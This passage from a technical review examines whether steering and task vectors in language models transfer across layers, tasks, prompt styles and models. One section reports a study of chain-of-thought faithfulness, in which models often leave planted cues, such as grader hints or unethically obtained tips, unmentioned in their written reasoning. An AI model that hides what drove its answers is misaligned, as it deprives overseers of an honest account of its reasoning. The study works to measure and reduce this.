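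Using one direction for all layers but fitting a separate strength for each would account for the growth of activations across layers, which confounds the existing transfer tests. This adds only 32 numbers, one per layer. Trying five strengths at each layer would take 160 tests, but setting each strength to a fixed percentage of the typical activation length, as Sampedro Mazon and colleagues do, would require no fitting. Neither their experiments nor those of Zeng and colleagues, who use one strength for all layers, test this design, because both use a different direction at each layer. A strength can only lengthen, shorten or reverse a vector, so this design cannot otherwise adjust the direction for individual layers.

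A linear map for each layer can also correct the direction, but it loses the savings from sharing one vector unless the same maps serve many tasks. A full map has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, about 16.8 million. For a single task, even the simplest useful map, a product of one column and one row, takes 8,192 numbers, twice as many as a separate vector. With 31 full maps, one for each layer except the one where the shared vector was made, storage would break even at 4,096 tasks, though the saving in training runs would come sooner.

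Yang and colleagues came close to testing this design on SST-2. They used a separate linear map to carry one target back to each layer, and this worked well at most layers. But they fitted each map using that layer's own trained vector, so they first needed the vectors this design is supposed to replace.

Another experiment by Morand and colleagues suggests that a map fitted for one task may not suit others. They trained a linear layer to clean each activation before inserting it into Phi-2, and the model recovered more names. But the cleaned activations were worse than the originals for predicting a landmark's country. They had trained the layer only to help recover names, and in the process some of the information about countries became harder to use.

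## Does a task vector carry over to other tasks, prompts and models?

A vector that worked at every layer could still fail with a different task, kind of prompt or model. Researchers usually make and test a vector on one task, with one kind of prompt, in one model. A few experiments change one of these and keep the same vector.

### Other tasks

Yang and colleagues trained a vector for SNLI at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, then added it to zero-shot prompts from their six other datasets. They did the same with the vector for capitals:

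| Test dataset | Vector trained on SNLI | Vector trained on capitals |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 46.21% | 9.39% |
| SNLI | – | 5.06% |
| Capitals | 1.30% | – |
| Capitalisation | 0.67% | 2.33% |
| SST-2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| TREC | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Antonyms | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Only the SNLI vector applied to RTE had much success. Both datasets test whether one sentence follows from another, and both use "true" and "false" as answers. The SNLI and RTE vectors were also moderately similar in all of the models tested. Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the shared labels and argue that a vector's direction depends strongly on the answer words it has to promote.

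But 46% is no better than guessing, because RTE's two labels are about equally common and a model that answered "true" or "false" at random would score about 50%. The SNLI vector may have transferred only the answer format, making the model answer "true" or "false" without helping it choose the correct one.

The skill may still have transferred despite the low score, though, because SNLI has a third label. Yang and colleagues describe the two datasets as sharing a two-label format, but their SNLI prompts include the question "True or maybe or false?". In RTE, "false" covers both statements that the text contradicts and statements that it leaves open. A model that had mastered SNLI would answer "maybe" to the open ones, and every "maybe" would be marked wrong in RTE. If 50 of 100 statements were true, 40 open and 10 contradicted, that model would score only 60%, and a fairly competent one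 could easily score 46%. Counting how often the model gave each answer would show which explanation is right.

The experiment also leaves unclear whether the SNLI and RTE vectors are similar because of the labels or the skill, since the two tasks share both. One could retrain the RTE vector with "yes" and "no" as the answers and check whether it still resembled the SNLI vector. One could also try the SNLI vector on true-or-false questions about geography, which use the same labels but require a different skill.

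The capitals vector scored 9.39% on RTE and 5.06% on SNLI, but it probably contributed little to either score. Unlike the prompts for the other datasets, the prompts for these two list the possible answers, so the model may sometimes pick the right one without the vector.

Transfer between tasks may also depend on the layer. A vector near the end of the model can only promote answer words, so it should carry over only to tasks with the same answers. An earlier vector might carry over more widely, but Yang and colleagues tested transfer only at the middle layer.

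### Adding two task vectors together

Yang and colleagues trained one middle-layer vector to translate English words into French ("dog" to "chien") and another to turn masculine words into feminine ones ("actor" to "actress"). They added the two vectors and tested the sum on a task that requires both steps, such as turning "actor" into "actrice". The sum did much better than a zero-shot prompt without a vector, and better than a prompt with examples of the combined task.

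Todd and colleagues had reported similar arithmetic with function vectors. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

This result is hard to explain if a task vector only promotes its answer words. The answers for the gender task are English words like "actress", and those for the translation task are French words of any kind. Adding these preferences together would favour both groups. To produce "actrice", the model has to combine "feminine" from one vector with "French" from the other, which suggests that the later layers apply both tasks to the same word.

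Some of the accuracy could still come from one vector alone. The French word "artiste" is the same for a man and a woman, so the translation vector could produce the right word without the gender vector. Testing each vector separately on the combined task would measure how much. The sum is also longer than either vector (about 1.4 times as long if they are perpendicular and equal in length), so each should also be tested when scaled up to that length.

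Task vectors are probably easier to add together when one answer can satisfy both tasks. A word can be both French and feminine, for example, but no single answer could satisfy both of the copying tasks whose vectors Xiong and colleagues mixed.

### With and without the surrounding sentence

Even when the task stays the same, extra text in the prompt can make a vector fail. Morand and colleagues trained vectors that make Phi-2 recover a name from one activation, either alone or with the original sentence in front of it. They then tested the two vectors for layer 20 in both settings:

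| Vector | Tested without the sentence | Tested with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the sentence | 64% | 15% |
| Trained with the sentence | 41% | 93% |
| Random | 0% | 0% |

The paper describes the loss from changing the setting as a "50% drop". That is about right if it means percentage points, since accuracy fell by 49 points for one vector and 52 for the other. As a share of the original accuracy, the losses were 77% and 56%.

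However, each of these comparisons also changes how hard the task is, because the model can copy the name only when it has the sentence. Comparing two vectors in the same setting is fairer. The vector trained with the sentence scored 41% when the sentence was absent, 23 points less than the vector made for that setting. The vector trained without the sentence scored 15% when it was present, 78 points less than the vector made for that setting. Training with the sentence therefore produced a vector that carried over much better.

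The drop from 64% to 15% of names recovered is surprising, because the model still has the same activation and the sentence only adds information. One possible reason is that this vector never followed ordinary text during training, so the model may try to continue the sentence instead of naming anyone. The other vector was always trained with both an activation and a sentence, and may have come to depend on both.

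Training on a mix of the two settings might produce one vector that works well in both. This would take no more compute than the existing training runs if the number of examples stayed the same, and Morand and colleagues already have the data.

### Worked examples and written instructions

A prompt can specify a task with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", instead of examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two kinds of prompt produce the same function vector.

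Davidson and colleagues adapted the recipe of Todd and colleagues, using instructions in place of examples. Llama 3.1 405B wrote instructions for 50 tasks, and they kept the five that worked best for each task. An instruction contains no answers to shuffle, so in the prompts for ranking the heads they replaced it with text unrelated to the task. The replacement was a string of sampled tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task, chosen to be about as probable under the model as the real instruction. They built the vector from the 20 highest-ranked heads.

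Instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but most of their heads were not the ones that the original method selects. The two sets of 20 heads had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after instruction training. These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average.

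Different heads can write the same thing into the residual stream, so the small overlap doesn't prove that the two vectors do different things. Davidson and colleagues therefore added both vectors at once after the same layer, about a third of the way through the model. This gave higher accuracy than either vector alone in all their main models except the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where that layer was a poor choice for instruction vectors. The two vectors apparently contain different information and don't interfere with each other. But some of the gain came from a stronger intervention, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some tests.

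Davidson and colleagues also combined the two methods to make two mixed vectors. One used the heads selected with instructions but took their average outputs from prompts with examples, and the other did the reverse. Both did worse than the ordinary vectors, though the drop was usually smaller for the one with instruction-selected heads. They infer that the heads that matter for instructions also play a small part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter for examples are less useful for instructions.

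A vector's accuracy also depends on the kind of prompt researchers test it on. Instruction vectors did well on zero-shot prompts but poorly on prompts with ten shuffled examples. A single accuracy figure for "the antonym vector" therefore omits how the vector was made and what kind of prompt it was added to. Davidson and colleagues note that their method may have missed a representation common to instructions and examples. Function vectors use only 20 heads, and the effect of instructions seems to be spread over more heads than the effect of examples.

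### Transfer between cues and datasets

Transfer looks better for chain-of-thought faithfulness, which Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. (They are not the Nguyen and colleagues who trained a vector on ten word pairs.) A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, is faithful if it discloses what influenced the answer. The researchers planted cues to a wrong answer in multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. Each cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about the grader or a tip obtained unethically.

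The steering vector was the model's average activation when its reasoning mentioned the cue, minus the average when it didn't. The vector was scaled to a length of 5 and added at every token the model generated. It worked reliably only in Google's Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models. With the professor's opinion as the cue, the share of answers that mentioned it rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 10 on the reasoning problems of BBH, and by 6 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

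They then tested vectors made for one cue on the other cues, and vectors made on one dataset on the other datasets. A vector made for the test setting usually didn't do much better than one made elsewhere. Across the three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with the effect of the vector made for the test setting (0.87 for cues and 0.97 for datasets), but hardly at all with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). Some vectors that had no effect on the dataset they were made on worked on a different one.

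The high correlations are partly an artefact. Both effects are measured on the same test questions and against the same runs without steering, so a chance fluctuation in those runs shifts both in the same direction. When Nguyen, Cox and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the smaller samples. That is plausible for datasets, but the result for cues is too noisy to conclude much.

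The vectors for Gemma 3 12B also provide some evidence about whether vectors from different layers are similar. On GPQA, the researchers chose a layer for each of the four cues separately, so the vectors came from layers 7, 12, 15 and 41. Three of the four had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, far above chance, so they share much of their direction despite coming from different cues and layers. Whichever three they are, the earliest and latest of their layers are at least eight apart.

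Every test applied each vector at its own layer, so the shared direction does not show that vectors transfer between layers. Vectors also did not need a shared direction to transfer between settings. The BBH vector came from an early layer and pointed in a different direction from the other datasets' vectors, but it still worked on those datasets.

If a vector's source hardly matters, perhaps adding any vector of the right size would have a similar effect. The GPQA results make this a reasonable concern. With the professor's opinion as the cue, steering made Gemma 3 12B start mentioning the cue in 22% of answers and stop mentioning it in 16%, so many of the changes offset each other. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues did not test random vectors, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from simply disturbing the model.

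On MMLU, disturbance is a less convincing explanation. The share of answers that mentioned the cue rose from 62% to 89%, so at least two thirds of the answers that had not mentioned it now did. A random disturbance should also have removed many of the existing mentions. After steering, the model chose the suggested option only slightly more often (35% of cases, up from 32%), while the share of those choices that it left unexplained fell from 31% to 5%.

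How the vector was made also mattered little. The researchers built other vectors from artificial texts and trained two more by gradient descent. One of those two was trained to make the model resolve to consider the hints in a problem, without naming any particular cue. On MMLU, all four methods raised the rate of mentions in Gemma 3 12B by 24 to 28 points. The vectors from real and artificial texts had a cosine similarity of 0.80.

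### When one direction fits badly

Some behaviours are hard to steer however researchers make the vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why, using contrastive activation addition on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that a vector that works on average can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

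Braun found that two geometrical measures predict how reliably a vector steers. One is directional agreement, which depends on the differences dᵢ between the positive and negative activations for each pair of prompts. The steering vector v is their average, and the agreement is

average of cos(dᵢ, v)

For example, suppose that activations have two numbers and that each behaviour has two pairs of prompts:

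| | First difference | Second difference | Steering vector | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| Behaviour B | (3, 6) | (3, −6) | (3, 0) | 0.45 |

Both behaviours have the same steering vector v, but it describes A much better than B. For B, most of each difference lies in the second number, which has to go up for one prompt and down for the other, so averaging removes it. If the model relies on that number, no fixed vector can be right for both prompts, and making v longer won't help.

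The other measure is separability. It compares how far the positive and negative activations lie along v. If the two groups have means μ₊ and μ₋ and the same standard deviation σ, the usual index is

d′ = (μ₊ − μ₋) / σ

When the means are 3 apart and σ is 1, d′ is 3, and a cut-off halfway between the means puts about 93% of activations in the right group. If σ is 6 instead, d′ is 0.5, and the same cut-off puts about 60% in the right group. Braun found that behaviours with better separated groups were easier to steer reliably.

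He concludes that steering is unreliable when one straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The two measures alone can't establish this, because badly written pairs of prompts would also lower the agreement and make the groups harder to tell apart. But he also made vectors from seven types of prompt, which pointed in distinct directions for the same behaviour and worked about equally well overall. A behaviour that was hard to steer with vectors from one type of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others, so the behaviour itself is a more likely cause of unreliable steering than the wording of the prompts.

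The work on faithfulness offers weak evidence against using separability to predict how well steering works. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect from an activation whether the model's reasoning mentions the cue. Across the four cues on GPQA, steering worked no better for cues where the probe was more accurate. But there were only four cues, all the probes were only modestly better than chance on new questions, and a probe's direction can differ from the steering vector's.

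Task vectors can have the same problem as behaviour B. Something similar happened with Markov chains at late layers in Yan and colleagues' small models. If the same happens with antonyms, the differences for "hot" and "big" will agree less in direction at a late layer than at a middle one. Directional agreement can be computed using only the activations used to make the vector, so one could measure it at every layer before running a sweep. But Braun's evidence concerns behaviours with two possible answers, so one would first have to check whether the measure also predicts accuracy on tasks like antonyms.

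### From a trained model to its base version

A task vector extracted from one model can work in another only if both models' activations have the same number of entries and a given direction has roughly the same effect in each. A base model and its instruction-trained version meet the first condition and have a good chance of meeting the second, because the additional training starts from the base model's weights.

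Davidson and colleagues tested transfer between models using instruction vectors, which generally work better when made in instruction-trained models than in base models. They took vectors from the instruction-trained versions and added them to the base versions at the same layer. In three base models, including Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose substantially and came close to the accuracy with the same vectors in the instruction-trained models. The base models could evidently do the tasks when given a suitable vector, but were less good at forming one from a written instruction.

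In the Llama 3.2 models, however, the transferred vectors had little effect or a slightly negative one. Davidson and colleagues note that these small models are distilled, meaning they learned partly by imitating larger ones. The 3B base model already produced a good instruction vector, so it may have had little to gain from another model's.

The study also tested four successive versions of OLMo 2 7B, an open model released at each stage of its training. Vectors made from instructions worked better after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and improved again after training on human preferences. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference. Vectors made from examples worked in all four versions, including the base model.

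A task vector probably can't be moved directly between unrelated models. Phi-2's activations have fewer numbers than Llama 3.1 8B's, so a vector from one can't be added to the other's. Mistral 7B's activations are the same size as Llama's, but the two models were trained separately, so a vector from Llama would probably be an arbitrary direction in Mistral. Davidson and colleagues suggest combining instruction vectors with a method by Lee and colleagues for converting steering vectors between models. This could give a model some of the benefits of instruction training without the training itself, but they have not tried it.
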